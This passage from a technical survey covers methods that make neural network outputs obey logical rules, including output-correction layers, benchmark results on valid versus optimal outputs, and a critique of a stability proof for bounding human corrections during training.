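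A second weakness is that v is an average over training examples. A network can therefore meet the condition on average while breaking the rule for individual articles, and it can break the rule more often on articles outside the training set. The results can also depend heavily on settings such as s. In the pendulum experiment, Seo and Arik found that the Lagrangian method was highly sensitive to its settings and its output was unreliable.

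### Output layers that make violations impossible

A rule can instead be built into the network's last step. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that takes any network's probabilities and changes them just enough that the most probable label is one the rule allows.

Consider again the article with probabilities of 0.14 for type 1, 0.23 for type 2 and 0.63 for neither. Suppose it cites obesity research, and that someone turns the obesity rule into a strict requirement, so that type 2 is the only allowed label. The layer works as follows:

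1. Among the allowed labels, pick the one with the highest probability, here type 2 at 0.23.
2. Find every other label whose probability is at least as high, less a small margin ε. With ε at 0.01, this is only "neither".
3. Average the probabilities of these labels and the chosen one, and put the chosen label ahead by ε. Type 2 gets 0.435 and "neither" gets 0.425.
4. Leave the other labels unchanged, so type 1 stays at 0.14.

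This is a shortcut for finding the nearest set of probabilities in which the allowed label has the highest probability. It sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary. If the allowed label has probability 0.2 and the others have 0.5 and 0.3, the nearest solution is about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, but the shortcut makes all three nearly equal. Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut and the nearest solution choose the same label.

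Rules that link several outputs need a compilation step before training. Suppose the network also predicts whether an article reports an insulin-pump trial and whether it reports a metformin trial. One rule requires type 1 for pump trials, and another requires type 2 for metformin trials. If the layer first set both trial predictions to true, no diabetes type would satisfy both rules. The compilation step therefore derives the missing rule that an article cannot report both trials. The layer then sets the outputs in a fixed order, allowing only values consistent with those already set.

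If the rules do not contradict each other, the final labels satisfy them for every input and any network, trained or not. But the user chooses the order in which the layer handles the labels, and this can matter more than the network's confidence. If the pump prediction comes first with a probability of 0.51, the layer keeps it and reverses a metformin prediction of 0.99. For a rule of the form "if A then B", handling A first prevents the layer from satisfying the rule simply by changing A to false.

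In the worst case, the computation needed for compilation grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that the rules link to a single output, directly or through derived rules. With ten possible values per output, each additional linked output multiplies this worst-case bound by ten.

The layer also removes part of the training signal. In the example, the new probabilities of type 2 and "neither" depend only on the sum of the old ones, so the gradient cannot train the network to prefer one over the other. Konathala and colleagues restore the missing signal by penalizing the distance between the probabilities before and after the layer.

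### Valid outputs and correct outputs

Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on finding the lowest-cost path across maps from the game *Warcraft II*. A valid path connects two opposite corners, and an optimal one also has the lowest possible cost.

| Use of the layer | Valid, 12 × 12 | Optimal, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Optimal, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
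| In training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| At prediction only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| In both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the larger maps, every path was valid but only about one in eight was optimal. The network also learned little of the rule, since without the layer the trained network was about as unreliable as the plain one. Krishna and colleagues found much the same with the "but" rule, where nearly all the benefit came from applying it at prediction time.

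Enforcing a true rule can lower accuracy. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) generates artificial tasks in which every example satisfies the rules. It compares CCN+, an older output layer, with a solver that finds the valid output requiring the fewest changes, and also tests a model that predicts the outputs one after another and never sees the rules. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a plain network.

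| Method | 80 training examples | 16,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CCN+ layer | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Solver | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| Sequential model without rules | +8.4 | +3.9 |

The CCN+ gain is smaller than its standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that such layers do worse because they correct outputs locally instead of computing the best overall correction. CASPER also corrects one output at a time, so it may share this weakness. The sequential model was the most accurate and its outputs rarely broke the rules, but they aren't guaranteed to follow them.

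A semantic probabilistic layer gives every invalid combination of outputs a probability of zero, as *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) explains. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends this approach to rules that combine logical statements with continuous quantities.

For numerical outputs, such as a set of doses with upper limits, *Pinet* (2025) projects the output onto the allowed region, which must be convex. CAffNet handles any number of linear limits, even if they change with the input, as long as at least one output satisfies them all. It checks combinations of limits, and there can be 1,023 of these for ten limits and more than a million for twenty. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) allows curved limits and corrects the output in repeated steps. Under certain regularity conditions, these steps make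 the remaining violation as small as the user wants.

All of these guarantees apply to the rule as written, whether or not it is correct. If the obesity rule is right for 80 per cent of the articles it matches, a layer that always enforces it will classify 80 per cent of them correctly. A network that would have reached 90 per cent on those articles without the rule loses ten percentage points, and more training data cannot recover them.

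The same limit applies to systems that check each step of an argument. In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts facts from a text and a program derives the answer from them. *CPUNeSy* states that its certificates cover the derivation, while the accuracy of the facts depends on a separate check against the text. On contracts, that check removed a quarter of one model's remaining wrong answers.

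### Limiting the human signal

Another kind of proposal limits how strongly a person can influence training. *SCI* (Meesala, 2025) describes a controller that keeps a network's "clarity" near a target. Clarity is 1 when the network puts all its probability on one interpretation and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Each update adds a human correction u, multiplied by a gain λ_h, to a signal that moves clarity towards the target.

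Meesala argues that human corrections cannot destabilise this process if

$$\lambda_h < \frac{\mu}{U c}$$

where U is the largest possible size of a correction, c is the sensitivity of clarity to corrections, and μ measures how strongly the controller can pull clarity back. Under this condition, the squared gap between clarity and its target is supposed to shrink at every step, apart from small terms for noise and step size.

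The proof has a gap. If e is the distance from the target, the previous line of the argument bounds the change in half the squared gap, for a small step, by

$$\eta\big(-\mu e^2 + \lambda_h U e\big)$$

The human term shrinks in proportion to e, but the controller's term shrinks in proportion to e², so the human term dominates near the target. With μ, U and c all equal to 1, a gain of 0.5 meets Meesala's condition, but at e = 0.2 the bound is +0.06η, which allows the gap to grow. The gap is guaranteed to shrink only until it reaches about λ_h U/μ, which here is 0.5, or half the clarity scale.

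The original conclusion would follow if corrections became weaker as clarity approached its target. People may do the opposite, since a clear but wrong explanation is a good reason for a strong correction. The proof also assumes that clarity has a usable gradient whenever it is below the target, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

Even a corrected proof would guarantee little about what the network learns. A network that is certain of the wrong diagnosis has perfect clarity. The controller also doesn't resist corrections that leave clarity unchanged, so a person who repeats the same mistake can gradually change the network a great deal. Meesala limits the size of each update and reverses changes that repeatedly reduce clarity, but neither safeguard detects this gradual change.

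The experiments used the controller only to decide how many times a fixed network should process an input. They did not test human corrections, and Meesala leaves human feedback to future work. The paper lists a default gain of 0.3 but not the values of μ, U and c needed to check the condition.

A blended label gives a simpler limit with no unknown constants. Blending changes the training signal at each logit by at most α, whatever the person advises. If the network can fit each group of articles separately, the advice also moves its final probabilities by at most α, which can still be enough to change a classification.
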